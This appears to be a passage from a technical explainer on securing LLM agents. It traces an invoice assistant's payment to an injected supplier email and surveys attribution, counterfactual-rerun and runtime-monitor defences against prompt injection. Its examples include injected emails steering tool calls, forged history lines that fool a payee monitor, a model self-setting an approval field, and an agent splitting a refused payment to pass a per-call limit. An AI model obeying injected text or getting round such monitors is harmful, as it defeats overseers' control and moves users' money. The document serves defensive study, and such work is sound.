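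Two checks depend less on those judges. In the first, the researchers put unique values into prompts and found 476 outputs that repeated them word for word. Sightline reported all 476, though a simple text search would too. The second, more informative check used a difficult group of 84 true flows found among Qwen3-8B's most confident outputs. In each, one replacement value left the output unchanged but another changed it. Sightline reported 79.8% of these flows, ContextCite 61.9% and leave-one-out 46.4%.

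Sightline took a median of 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call on one GPU with 48 GB of memory. Recording the same numbers while Qwen3-8B generated its answer added about 2% to the generation time.

### Reading calls to closed models

Many applications use models whose attention weights and gradients aren't available. For these, Sightline can use surrogate reading, which runs the recorded prompt and output through an open model and uses that model's own readout and threshold. The structural argument then applies to the surrogate's calculations, and whether the closed model used the same inputs is an empirical question.

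Xu and colleagues tested this by treating each of their four models as closed and letting the others read its calls. Macro-F1 changed by −4.2 to +3.2 points compared with each model reading its own calls. With Qwen3-8B as the reader, the method scored over 14 points higher than matching text between the placeholder and the output. The method works between small open models, but this is little evidence of how well it works on a frontier model that can follow a hint the surrogate would overlook.

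Štorek and colleagues tested a much larger gap in model size. They used Qwen 3 0.6B to analyse AgentDojo runs by GPT OSS 120B, which is 200 times larger, and F1 for detecting violations changed by at most 0.7 points. This is encouraging, but a language model made the final decision in that test, and finding the most suspicious passages is easier than judging every label.

Hidden reasoning is another obstacle. If a provider returns only the final tool call, the surrogate has no access to the text that the closed model generated before it. Xu and colleagues switched off reasoning in all their models, so their results don't cover this case.

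### The AgentDojo replay

To see how Sightline would work in an agent, Xu and colleagues replayed 120 turns in which a Qwen3-8B agent under attack had called a tool. They compared each tool call with the inputs before it and calibrated on whole episodes, tolerating a miss rate of 5% instead of 1%.

Sightline removed 50.0% of the label creep that merging would have caused and missed 3.9% of true flows per episode. AttnTrace removed 38.3%, and each of the others removed at most 15.7%. The researchers then applied a rule that blocks consequential calls with an untrusted label, and it blocked all 34 calls that carried out an attack.

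That last result is weaker evidence than it seems. Merging all labels would also have stopped these calls, and the worst of the other methods let through only one on average. With no failures in 34 cases, the true failure rate could still be about 8%. The purpose of removing extra labels is to let the agent finish more legitimate tasks, but the replay didn't measure how many it could finish without them.

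### Emails A, B and C

In the action call, the tracker should score each tool call separately, as in the replay, because the emails affected the payment and the note differently. The scores might look like this, again with invented numbers and a calibrated threshold of −1.5:

| Placeholder | `schedule_payment` | `save_note` |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User's request | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| Email A | 5.1 | −0.9 |
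| Email B | −3.2 | −4.0 |
| Email C | −0.6 | 4.4 |

The tracker drops B's label from both calls. It keeps C's label on the payment, although C supplied none of the text and its score is low. A threshold of 0 would have dropped that label. The tracker also keeps A's label on the note, which is probably wrong, but keeping the miss rate low means accepting some wrong labels. The note then enters the database with labels for the user, A and C, and Wednesday's payment inherits those three labels but not the newsletter's.

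The sorting call needs a different solution. Its output is "routine, routine, urgent", and each email determined one of the words, so even a perfect estimate would keep all three labels, including B's. The program then branches on this output, so the control label on the payment would lead back to the newsletter. The company can avoid this by making a separate sorting call for each email. The word "urgent" would then come from a call that contained only C, and the tracker could record that with the branch.

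A score of −0.6 is enough reason to keep a label, but not enough to tell a supplier that their email caused an early payment. Before making that claim, someone should change the sentence in C and rerun the action call.

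## Testing whether an input changed the next action

Someone can test whether email C changed the action by rerunning the action call with C altered and checking whether the model still requests the payment. This counterfactual test examines what the model would have done instead, while most attribution scores measure only how a recorded output depends on its prompt.

In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that anyone who explains an agent's behaviour by something in its history should test the explanation with an executed counterfactual, or use an estimate validated against such tests.

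### The test for email C

1. Use the recorded prompt and settings to rebuild the state just before the action call. Disconnect the tools, so that the model can request a payment but no money moves.
2. Decide what counts as the same action. Here it is any call to `schedule_payment` for the invoice in email A.
3. Write a version of email C with the same sender, format and length that doesn't mention payment dates.
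4. Run the original prompt and the altered prompt several times each, alternating between them.
5. Compare the share of runs that request the payment.

The original prompt needs reruns too, because the model's choice is partly random. Tuesday's recorded run shouldn't count as one of these reruns, since the company is investigating it because it ended in a payment.

Suppose the payment occurs in 90% of the original reruns and 50% of the altered ones. A normal approximation gives the number of runs needed for each prompt:

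```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.9 − 0.5)²
  = 7.84 × 0.34 / 0.16
  ≈ 16.7, so 17 runs of each prompt
```

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the test's power) of detecting a difference of this size. Detecting a smaller difference takes far more runs. If the altered prompt still led to payment 80% of the time, the company would need about 200 runs of each prompt.

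Seventeen runs of each prompt is also a slightly optimistic estimate. If 15 of the 17 runs with the original prompt produce a payment, and 9 of the 17 with the altered prompt do, the estimated drop is 35 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 7 to 64. But Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better, gives a p-value of 0.057, just above the 5% threshold. An experiment planned for that test would need about 25 runs of each prompt.

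Even a clear result doesn't establish what caused Tuesday's payment in particular. Suppose the application would pay on Tuesday in 90 of 100 runs with C's request, and in 50 of those same 100 runs without it. Between 40 and 50 of the 90 payments would depend on the request, so the chance that Tuesday's payment did is between 44% and 56%. The company could tell the supplier that the email made early payment much more likely, but not that it would otherwise have waited until Friday to pay.

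### Three defences that rerun the agent

Making 34 model calls is practical in an investigation but not before every action a live agent takes, so some published defences against prompt injection use one or a few reruns.

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reruns the agent with the same outside text but replaces the user's request with a neutral task, such as summarising the content and carrying out any instructions in it. If the rerun produces a tool call similar to one in the original run, the call didn't depend on the user's request, and MELON stops the agent. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, this reduced the average attack success rate from 16.1% to 0.2%, with about twice as many model calls. When there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 80.4% to 68.0%. All nine false alarms came from tasks in which the user told the agent to follow instructions from an outside source.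 "Deal with today's supplier emails" is close to such a task, so MELON might stop ordinary payments too. Its alarm also wouldn't identify which email was responsible.

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the user's request and the agent's past actions but rewrites the outside text. A model turns structured data into prose, changes commands into third-person statements and weakens claims that an action is necessary. AttriGuard blocks a proposed tool call if the agent no longer makes it after reading the rewritten text. No attack from a fixed set succeeded, but the defense kept the agent from completing about 3% of tasks and roughly doubled token use. Attackers who knew the design and could repeatedly refine their text succeeded in 6.6% of cases with Gemini 2.5. The AgentDojo figures leave out 62 of 944 attack cases because the attack needed no tool call or the user had let untrusted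 text decide the action.

AttriGuard would probably allow the early payment, because the rewritten email C would still state that supplier invoices should be paid today. If the model makes the same tool call after the rewriting, the email's commanding tone wasn't necessary for that call, but its content may still have changed the action.

Whenever a tool returns text, *AgentSentry* (2026) saves a snapshot and repeats the agent's next decision under up to four conditions. Each condition pairs either the user's request or a masking prompt with either the returned text or a cleaned version of it. The masking prompt asks the model to quote any passages that try to control the agent, and the cleaned version leaves out the quoted passages. If the model fails to quote a passage, comparing the conditions can't reveal that passage's effect.

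In the reported setup, AgentSentry runs each condition once, with deterministic settings. This is fast and repeatable, but it can hide a moderate influence. If changing C lowered the chance of payment from 90% to 60%, payment would still be the most likely action, so both deterministic runs would probably pay. Random sampling with only one run per condition can also miss an influence, because the outcome of each run depends on chance. With the 90% and 50% figures, only 45% of attempts would show the original paying and the altered version not paying.

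### What to replace and where to restart

Deletion can change the meaning of the remaining text, so the test replaces the request in email C instead. When Zhu and colleagues deleted the user's request rather than replacing it with a neutral task, the success rate of one type of attack rose from 0.95% to 2.70%. Their explanation is that a model given only tool outputs may treat them as examples and invent plausible tool calls.

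A neutral replacement is hard to write. "Our office is closed on Friday" gives the assistant a reason to pay sooner, even though it doesn't ask for early payment. "Please pay on Friday" adds a competing request, so it tests whether the assistant follows the sender's dates, not whether it would have paid without C. A sentence about the supplier's new telephone number would be better. Using several replacements reduces the risk that the effect of any one of them distorts the result.

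The point where the test restarts determines which effect it measures. Restarting before the action call keeps the sorting call's original result, "urgent", so the test measures only C's effect on the choice between `schedule_payment` and `hold_invoice`. If the test restarts before the sorting call and that call returns "routine" for the altered C, the program leaves the whole batch until Friday, and the share of payments on Tuesday falls to zero. Pakhomov and Nijkamp likewise distinguish the direct effect of what the agent reads from the total effect, which includes changes that have already happened elsewhere.

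The company needs two tests to explain Wednesday's payment. It can replace the saved note in Wednesday's prompt to see whether the note changed the payment. It can also alter C in Tuesday's prompt to see whether C produced the note.

### When two actions count as the same

AgentSentry counts an action as unchanged only if the tools and arguments are the same after it standardises their format. It would treat `4200` and `4200.00` as equal, but would count a reworded payment reference as a change. AttriGuard compares the tools first, then the arguments, and consults a judge model only if the arguments differ. MELON compares short descriptions of the tool calls by meaning. For an outgoing email, it compares only the recipient, so it can miss an attack that changes the message.

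The comparison should exclude text that the model writes around the tool call. When Zhu and colleagues changed MELON to compare whole outputs instead of tool calls alone, attack success rose from 0.95% to 17.33%, because the same malicious call came with different wording. But comparing only tool calls misses attacks that work through the reply to the user, such as a recommendation to buy something expensive. Such attacks made up 48 of the 66 that MELON missed in one analysis.

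For the invoice assistant, the definition depends on what the company is testing. If it is testing whether C brought the payment forward, any payment of A's invoice counts. If it is testing whether A determined the amount, the amounts must match exactly. The company should choose the definition before it sees the results, or it may pick the one that produces a difference.

### Several emails that act together

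As with the duplicated copies of email C, altering one email at a time can miss an effect when either email is enough. It can also exaggerate an effect when two emails are needed together, for example when one asks the company to follow the terms in a separate notice and the other contains the notice. The table shows the share of runs that pay in each situation when the company keeps or neutralises each email:

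| Left unchanged | Either is enough | Both are needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both emails | 90% | 90% |
| First only | 90% | 50% |
| Second only | 90% | 50% |
| Neither | 50% | 50% |

If the action requires both inputs, altering either one alone might lower the share of runs that take the action by 40 points, and altering both together would also lower it by 40. Adding the two separate drops would give 80 points, which overstates their combined effect.

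Shapley values divide the effect fairly by averaging what each email adds over every order in which the emails could be added. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) notes that Causal Agent Replay, a method that reruns an agent from a changed step, uses them for steps that interact. In this example, each email gets 20 points in both situations. Because the scores are the same, they don't show whether blocking one email would have been enough, so an investigator should keep the four percentages as well.

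Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Five emails have 32 combinations, so testing each one 17 times takes 544 runs. The company can instead start by altering all the emails except the invoice. If the share of payments doesn't fall, it can stop, though a test with too few runs could miss a small fall. If the share does fall, the company can alter smaller groups. If altering the whole group lowers the share but altering any smaller part of it doesn't, that suggests several emails were each enough to prompt the payment.

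### Replaying the rest of the run

Testing the next action requires only the model call, because the recorded prompt already contains the results of earlier tools. Following the run further is harder because the altered run may request a tool call that the original run never made, such as `hold_invoice`, and the trace has no result for it. Reusing recorded results is therefore safe and easy only until the two runs diverge. After that, the company needs a simulated tool or a sandbox with a copy of the inbox and the payment system. *CausalFlow* (2026), which replaces one step of a failed run, has to execute all the later steps again.

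The restored copy may also differ from the original system. In ReplayRCA, a benchmark set in a simulated back office, Canale and Soulis re-execute every recorded action and check that each result matches the recording byte for byte. They then let the agent continue five times from a changed action and five times from the original action. They subtract the second success rate from the first to remove any success that came from restarting the agent rather than from the change.

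Restored copies need to be compared with the live run as well as with each other. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random. Under matched random seeds, five copies of each state always agreed with each other, but they diverged from the live run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of the 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and saving it removed every difference. The experiment didn't use a language model, so it doesn't show how often an agent would behave differently. The final score was the same in every run, so checking only the outcome would have missed the fault.

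The provider of a hosted model may point the model's name to a new version or change its hidden instructions or serving software, and the company can't undo these changes. If the company ran the original prompt on Thursday and the altered one on Friday, an update between them could look like an effect of email C. Alternating the two prompts protects the comparison from such updates, but the model may still differ from the one that ran on Tuesday. If today's model makes the payment in only 10% of the original reruns, either Tuesday's payment was a rare outcome or the model has changed. Rerunning a fixed set of prompts every day would help the company tell which.

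### How NeuroTaint looks for influence

NeuroTaint, built by Cai and colleagues, examines a run after it has finished. It first builds a provenance graph, in which each node is a tool call with its arguments, labels and session. Each edge records a label, the check that found the link and a confidence score. Because the labels persist in memory, the graph can connect Wednesday's payment to Tuesday's emails.

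When a run reaches a sink, NeuroTaint looks for content flow with up to four checks, from the cheapest to the most expensive:

1. It searches the sink's arguments for a unique marker that it added to the source text. This check has to be in place during the run, and it changes what the agent reads.
2. It measures how much text the source and an argument share in the same order, and reports a match at 15% of the shorter one. The threshold is low because arguments are short.
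3. It converts the source and the argument into embeddings and compares their meaning. This can link the saved note to C even though the wording changed.
4. It splits a long source into chunks and compares each one, so that the rest of a web page doesn't hide one relevant paragraph.

NeuroTaint tests for control influence only if these checks find nothing. It then replaces one source with a placeholder, such as a message that the search found no relevant information, and assesses whether the agent would still call the sink.

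By that description, NeuroTaint would miss C's effect on Tuesday's payment. The supplier and the amount match email A, so the content checks succeed and the control step never runs. The same would happen on Wednesday, when the payment's arguments match the new invoice and the note supplies only the timing. A team that used this design would need to run the control step for every source whose content doesn't appear in the arguments. The team would also need to neutralise sources in groups, because neutralising them one at a time, as NeuroTaint does, can identify two sources that are needed together but not two that are each sufficient on their own.

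It is also doubtful that NeuroTaint ever reruns the agent; it seems to predict what a second run would do. Cai and colleagues define control influence by what happens in a second execution, and one of their examples says that the analyser "re-queries the agent". But in the abbreviated prompt they publish, a judge model receives the original and altered contexts and must decide whether the agent would still make the call. It outputs yes or no, with a confidence score and reasons. They also describe the overhead as queries to an auditor's model, averaging 457 tokens.

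A rerun shows what the agent's own model does with the altered prompt. A judge model only predicts this, and may predict that the agent will obey an instruction it usually ignores. Its yes-or-no answer also can't show that the probability of an action fell from 90% to 50%, and Cai and colleagues warn that its confidence score is self-reported, not a calibrated probability. The prediction takes much less computation than 34 reruns, so it is useful for choosing which actions to test. Before relying on it, a team should rerun a sample of the judged cases and measure how often the judge was right. The team should also save the judge's model, prompt and answer, because *AgentTriage* (2026), a paper on investigating security incidents in agents, points out that nobody can check a model's judgement without running that model again.

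### Results on TaintBench

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, a benchmark that they built themselves. It has 20 scenarios for each of 20 agent frameworks. Half of the 400 scenarios contain a flow from source to sink. With GPT-4.1 mini as the agent, NeuroTaint had a precision of 0.921 and a recall of 0.935, against 0.505 and 0.540 for a baseline in the style of FIDES. The table shows how many scenarios each tool classified correctly:

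| Scenario | Total | NeuroTaint | FIDES-style baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact or close copying | 60 | 60 | 45 |
| Rewording over several steps | 42 | 35 | 31 |
| Flow across sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Control influence | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Other flows | 28 | 27 | 10 |
| No flow, but a similar topic | 14 | 0 | 5 |
| No flow, and the model could know the answer already | 6 | 5 | 3 |
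| Other scenarios without a flow | 180 | 179 | 86 |

NeuroTaint raised a false alarm in all 14 scenarios where the source and the sink shared a topic but had no flow between them. Such cases make up 7% of the scenarios without a flow, but they would be common in an inbox full of invoices, so NeuroTaint's precision there could be much lower than 0.921.

The baseline's results are a poor indication of how FIDES itself would perform. The baseline treats a known path from source to sink as evidence of a flow, whereas merging every label would have marked all the control-influence cases within a session. It also reported nothing in four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. This may reflect a problem with the integration. The two tools had almost identical scores on two existing benchmarks, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, but those benchmarks label unsafe actions rather than flows.

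The 37 of 40 control-influence cases also need careful reading, because Cai and colleagues labelled each scenario by the flow they had designed it to contain. Two of them reviewed the templates and sample runs, but the labels don't come from rerunning the agent without the source. A judge that recognises the intended attack would therefore score well even if it predicted the agent's behaviour badly.

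This problem became visible with stronger agents, as NeuroTaint's recall fell to 0.905 with GPT-4.1, 0.547 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.521 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Recall fell partly because these agents sometimes ignored the attack. No flow occurred in those runs, but the fixed label still counted the lack of a detection as a miss. The published figures don't separate these cases from flows that occurred and went undetected, but labelling each run by a counterfactual test would separate them. Wang and colleagues list the work as a preprint without peer review.

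### Recorded reasoning as evidence

Many models write reasoning before they request a tool. If Tuesday's trace contains the sentence "the supplier in email C wants payment today", an investigator has a good reason to test C first. The sentence may also have helped cause the tool call, because the model's earlier text is part of its input when it generates the call.

The sentence doesn't prove that C mattered, since a model can cite text that it didn't use. AttriGuard (He et al.) doesn't rely on an agent's explanation, because a model that has followed injected text can then produce a plausible justification for the action. An attacker can also supply that justification in the email.

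Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a 2026 experiment that suggests models treat their own reasoning differently from other text. The experiment placed identical false claims either in a model's own thoughts or in messages from a user, a tool or memory. The models explicitly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often when they appeared in the messages. An error in an agent's reasoning can therefore keep influencing it even if it would have challenged the same error in an email.

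Keeping the old reasoning in the altered prompt can therefore hide C's effect, as it can with attribution scores. AttriGuard has this weakness in principle, since it keeps the agent's past actions word for word, including any text written with them. It is safer to restart from the point before the model first read C and let it write new reasoning. To test the sentence itself, the investigator can leave C unchanged, remove the sentence from the reasoning and let the model continue. If the payment rate then falls from 90% to 50%, the sentence contributed to the decision. If it stays at 90%, the model may have taken the request directly from the email, or the sentence may only have justified a choice the model would have made anyway.

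## Checking rules while the application runs

Rerunning the action call 34 times can help explain Tuesday's payment, but it can't stop the payment from going out. To stop a payment, a monitor has to finish checking it after the model requests it and before the harness makes it. In runtime verification, the established technique for this, a monitor reads a program's events one at a time and checks them against a written rule. The rule only has to specify which payments may go ahead, not why the model requested them.

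### From an event to a verdict

1. When the model requests a tool, the harness holds the call and emits an event with the tool's name, its arguments and the run's identifier.
2. An extraction step translates the event into the rule's own terms, such as `pay(Supplier A)`.
3. The monitor updates its state, which contains whatever the rule needs to remember about earlier events.
4. The monitor returns a verdict, such as allowed, violated or undecided.
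5. The harness runs the tool, refuses it or asks the user.
6. If the tool runs, the harness emits a second event with the result, so that the monitor can tell a completed payment from an attempted one.

Errors in the extraction step can prevent a correct rule from raising an alarm. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* identifies types of action by words in the tools' names. At first, its list of words for approvals included "ack", for "acknowledge", which also matched `invite_user_to_slack`. Calls to that tool and a similar one counted as approvals and suppressed every later alarm in the same run. A company with only three tools can avoid this by assigning each tool to an action type by hand.

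The events must also contain enough information to apply the rule. According to *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026), a monitor can be exact only if it can distinguish any two runs that need different verdicts. In one of the paper's tests, removing the incident identifiers let an approval for one incident authorise a report about another. The invoice assistant would make the same mistake if its approval events didn't name the invoice.

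### What a rule needs to remember

The offline study in *Formal Runtime Verification* divides rules into four classes. The examples here are for the invoice assistant.

| The rule depends on | The monitor remembers | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The current call | Nothing | Refuse any payment above €10,000 |
| Earlier events | Known payees, approvals | Pay only suppliers in the company's register |
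| Elapsed time | Earlier events and their times | Pay early only with an approval less than 24 hours old |
| The meaning of text | Whatever its interpreter needs | Don't save a note that changes when invoices get paid |

A rule from the second class might state in plain words that the assistant may pay only a payee that a trusted record has already named. In temporal logic, which adds operators for past and future to ordinary logic, this becomes:

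```
□ ∀p ( pay(p) → ◆ known(p) )
```

The symbol □ means "at every step", ∀p means "for every payee p", and ◆ means "now or at some earlier step". Suppose the harness fetches the supplier register at the start of each run, and only the accounts team can edit the register. On Tuesday, the monitor would go through these steps:

| Event | Known payees | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The register returns two suppliers | Supplier A, Supplier D | No payment to check |
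| The inbox returns emails A, B and C | Unchanged | No payment to check |
| The sorting call returns its three words | Unchanged | No payment to check |
| The model requests `schedule_payment` for Supplier A | Unchanged | Allowed |
| The model requests `save_note` | Unchanged | The rule doesn't apply |

If an email contained a request to pay Supplier X, the monitor would block the payment, because an email isn't a trusted record and can't be used to add X to the list. If the payment tool also accepted an account number, the rule would have to cover that too, since a fraudster can put a new account number beside a genuine supplier's name.

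The rule correctly allows Tuesday's payment to Supplier A, because email C changed the timing and not the payee. Stopping the early payment takes a rule with a time limit:

```
□ ∀p,a ( early_pay(p, a) → ◆[0,24h] approved(p, a) )
```

Here *a* is the amount, and the approval must be no more than 24 hours old. Neither Tuesday's nor Wednesday's payment has such an approval, because "deal with today's supplier emails" names no payee or amount. The monitor would stop both without needing to establish that C was responsible. It would also interrupt early payments that the company has a good reason to make.

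### AgentSpec, Progent and AgentArmor

Many published systems use simpler rules than these. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, give each rule a trigger, conditions to check and a response. The payee rule would look like this:

```
rule @unknown_payee
trigger schedule_payment
check   !payee_in_register
enforce user_inspection
end
```

When a rule is violated, AgentSpec can stop the agent, ask the user, run a fixed action, or report the violation to the model so it can plan something else. A developer writes `payee_in_register` as an ordinary function that can examine the run so far. This lets AgentSpec handle some rules about earlier events, but anyone auditing the rule also has to read the function.

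In a simulated household, AgentSpec reduced hazardous actions to zero in all ten categories of risk, while the share of safe tasks completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The researchers had written the rules from descriptions of those same risks, so the result shows that AgentSpec can express the necessary rules but doesn't show that a company would think of them in advance. OpenAI's o1 also wrote rules from a sample of risky code cases, and these caught 87% of the risky code in the remaining cases. The driving rules o1 wrote prevented violations in only five of eight scenarios.

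*Progent* (2025) wraps each tool in a policy that allows or forbids calls. It can also have a model write a policy for each user request and update it after a tool returns a result. That result may come from an attacker, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that it could cause the update to loosen the restrictions. In the example, email C might lead the updating model to treat same-day payment as part of the task.

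AgentArmor, another research system, turns the trace into a dependence graph, whose edges link each action to the data and earlier steps it depended on. Its rules can then restrict actions based on what influenced them, for example by forbidding payments that depend on an outside email. AgentSpec and Progent would need a separate tracker for this. However, any edge that passes through a model call is an estimate, and if the graph lacked the edge from email C, the rule would allow the payment.

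### Replaying recorded attacks

The offline study tested temporal rules on recorded runs from AgentDojo and STAC, using an existing monitor called MonPoly. STAC is a set of 483 attack chains that end in a harmful step after a series of individually harmless calls. The researchers wrote five general rules, each of which requires an approval before a certain type of action:

- deleting or cancelling something
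- switching off a protection
- committing money
- sending data out
- changing a device or setting.

The rules flagged the harmful last step in 71.8% of the STAC chains. On AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o, they flagged 70.1% of successful attacks, but also 29.3% of the 123 runs without an attack.

In practice, each of the five rules amounted to a check on a single call. The user in AgentDojo states the task once and cannot approve anything later, so a rule that requires approval before a payment flags every payment. In the banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs. Checking tool names against a list of risky words would have given the same verdicts.

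STAC contains a few approvals, but not all of them clearly came from a person. In one chain, the agent called `confirm_for_deletion` and then `delete`, and the rule treated the first call as approval for the second. The event the monitor received didn't show that a person had confirmed the deletion.

Missing approvals are a weakness of these attack benchmarks, not of agent traces in general. In τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, the user gives permission before the agent changes anything in 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs. But τ-bench has no attacks, so the study couldn't measure detection on it.

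The payee rule made real use of earlier events. On the banking tasks, replacing the general payment rule with the payee rule reduced false alarms from 44% to 24% of harmless runs, but also reduced detection from 79.2% to 70.0%. That comparison included only 25 harmless runs, but across all the models in AgentDojo's records, the payee rule removed 75 false alarms in 700 harmless runs. Stopping 24% of harmless runs would still be too much for most companies.

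Some attacks fall outside such rules. About 29% of the STAC cases involve harmful text or misplaced trust in a tool's result. The rules can flag these cases only if the agent also takes a listed action, such as sending the text. Other cases end in actions that none of the five rules covers, such as calendar changes. On R-Judge, a set of agent records in which much of the harm is in the content, the rules flagged 23.6% of unsafe records and 16.3% of safe ones.

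The records also lack timestamps, so the study tested time limits only on logs the researchers wrote themselves. MonPoly correctly allowed an export 12 hours after consent and flagged the same export at 48 hours. These tests confirm that the logic works but don't measure how often time limits catch attacks.

### When the history is forged

A rule about earlier events depends on a reliable record of those events. In the payee test, the monitor searched earlier messages for text formatted as a recipient or sender field. When the researchers added one such line, containing the attacker's account, to each of the 403 banking runs that the rule had flagged, the monitor accepted the attacker as a known payee in 94% of them.

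The corrected rule accepts a payee only if the name came back in response to a lookup that the agent had actually made. None of the planted lines worked after that change, and detection and false alarms stayed the same. Without an attacker, the two versions of the rule gave identical results, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the flaw. The fix fails if an attacker can change the database that answers the lookup or forge a lookup that matches the planted text.

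The same problem arises with any field that the monitored model writes. If `schedule_payment` had an argument called `approved`, the model could set it to true because of an instruction in email C. The approval event should come from the screen where the user clicked a button. In one of Ferrando's tests, a report's arguments included a claim that someone had approved it, and the monitor ignored the claim.

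### Using several monitors together

No single rule language suits every check. A temporal monitor is good at checking order and deadlines, while an ordinary program can more easily inspect the text of a report. Ferrando's AgenticRV lets different monitors share one stream of events. Each monitor receives only the fields it needs, and a common policy combines their verdicts.

He tested it on a workflow that responds to computer incidents. A temporal monitor allowed a repair only if there had been an approval within the previous six steps and a backup within the previous three. It also refused reports that the application had classified as secret. A second monitor checked each report's destination and looked for a secret key in its text. Scripts made 34 tool requests, six of them unsafe. Each monitor alone let two unsafe requests through, but together they stopped all six and blocked no safe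 ones.

Ferrando designed the unsafe requests for these rules, so the six-out-of-six result is not a detection rate. He also ran the workflow four times with a small Llama model choosing the actions. Those runs illustrate how the parts connect but don't measure how often a model would request something unsafe.

His paper points out that counting steps can let an old approval pass as a recent one if someone later filters out diagnostic events to save work, because fewer steps then separate the approval from the repair. A limit in hours avoids this problem.

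### Fixed rules or a model that reads the trace

Fixed rules are fast. In Ferrando's measurements, one monitor added about 0.3 milliseconds to a tool call, and eight added about 0.9. These figures exclude any substantial work by the monitors themselves. Xu and colleagues timed a model judge at about 13 seconds for one judgement. A fixed rule also gives the same verdict whenever it receives the same events, so an investigator can check the verdict by replaying the log.

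A fixed rule can't detect that "Pay supplier invoices on the day they arrive" is an instruction about payments unless someone anticipated the wording. A model can, but it can also miss the instruction or follow text in the trace that tells it to approve the note.

Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, divide the work between the two. In their system, TRAC, a labeller, which can be a language model, decides which simple statements are true at each step, such as "an invoice arrived". A temporal rule then determines whether the sequence is acceptable. TRAC rewrites the rule after every step so that it states what still has to happen. For the rule that the assistant must eventually pay or hold every invoice, the rewriting looks like this, where ◇ means "now or at some later step":

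```
Start            □( invoice → ◇(pay ∨ hold) )
Invoice arrives  ◇(pay ∨ hold) ∧ □( invoice → ◇(pay ∨ hold) )
Assistant pays   □( invoice → ◇(pay ∨ hold) )
```

The middle line shows an outstanding duty, which the payment then removes. This rule can never produce a violation, because an assistant that hasn't paid yet might still pay tomorrow. The company would need to add a deadline, for example by checking every open invoice when Friday's payment round closes.

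Alamdari and colleagues compared TRAC with models acting as judges, which read a whole log and checked it against rules in plain English. The logs came from simulated deliveries, cooking and science tasks. TRAC with a small labelling model matched or beat much larger judge models. Giving the judges the correct label for every step didn't reliably help, which suggests the judges had trouble with the order of events and not only with recognising them.

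In a separate test with artificial logs, smaller models began to make mistakes when about ten steps separated two related events. Larger models handled that pattern but became less accurate on more complex ones.

The comparison favours TRAC somewhat, because the correct answers came from TRAC's own rules with perfect labels. If a formula differed slightly from its English version, the judge would lose points for following the English. The models, which included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

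TRAC's verdicts are guaranteed only if the labels are correct. The labellers were 98–99% accurate on the science tasks but only 77–79% accurate on the deliveries. One wrong label can leave a rule permanently violated, so a variant of TRAC restarts the rule after each violation. That works for counting violations, but a monitor that controls payments shouldn't simply do the same, because the restart could erase valid approvals or the record that one was withdrawn.

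For the invoice assistant, fixed rules should decide payments because the payee, amount and date are structured fields. A model could label saved notes, and the harness could hold any note that appears to change how the assistant pays.

### Predicting a violation

Another version of TRAC tries to act before a violation occurs. It samples several possible continuations from the agent's model, checks each against the rules, and estimates the chance of a violation within the next three steps. If the chance is too high, it intervenes in one of three ways:

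- It generates five outputs and chooses the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- It adds a reminder of the threatened rule to the prompt.
- It uses the output of a second model whose prompt asks only for compliance with the rules.

Alamdari and colleagues ran each method 40 times in each environment. For every combination of model and environment, at least one intervention reduced the violation rate without a significant loss in task performance. The best intervention varied, so a company would have to test the interventions on its own application.

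Prediction also takes many extra model calls. Ten continuations of three steps each would mean 30 calls before a single action. The published method assumes that no new input arrives during those steps, so it couldn't account for an email that the assistant hasn't read yet. In *Watchdogs and Oracles*, Ferrando (2025) also sees a role for language models in prediction, but argues that enforcement should remain formal and that the monitor should discard predictions it can't verify.

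### Blocking, asking and logging

The monitor can prevent a payment only if its verdict arrives before the harness executes the call. If the monitor runs in parallel and the harness doesn't wait, the money may leave first, and the company can then only raise an alarm or try to recover it. The harness therefore needs a deadline for the verdict and a default for when the monitor crashes or misses that deadline. The default can be to refuse the call (failing closed) or allow it (failing open). Payments should fail closed, since the invoice can wait until Friday, but a tool that only formats a summary can fail open.

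Simultaneous calls create another race. Suppose the company limits payments to €5,000 a day, and two runs request €4,200 and €3,000 at the same time. If the monitor checks both before either payment is complete, each appears to be within the limit. The harness has to check and release one payment before it checks the next, or reserve the amount during the check. Ferrando's proof that blocking works depends on this and on every payment passing through the check.

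A refused call should stay in the log but not count as a completed payment. A rule that the model must never request an unapproved payment stays violated after the first such request, so a harness that blocks on any violation would then refuse approved payments too. A rule that the current payment must have an approval avoids this problem.

Asking the user is useful when a rule can't separate good calls from bad ones. In AgentSpec's tests, one rule flagged 24 programs for loading data unsafely. Researchers inspected all 24 and found them harmless, but automatic blocking would have stopped them. When a user approves a payment, the approval should apply only to the exact payee and amount on the screen, and the harness should check the other rules again before paying, because the user may take hours to reply.

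Logging without blocking is a sensible way to introduce a rule, because the company can count how many ordinary payments the rule would have stopped before letting it stop any. The offline study's five general rules raise false alarms, so the study recommends them only for selecting runs for a person to review.

Neither a log-only trial nor a replay of recorded runs shows how the agent behaves after a refusal. If the harness refuses a payment of €12,000 because of the €10,000 limit, the model might request two payments of €6,000. Each would pass a check on the current call alone, so the monitor also needs a limit on the total paid to each supplier over a period.

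## Finding the step that caused a failure

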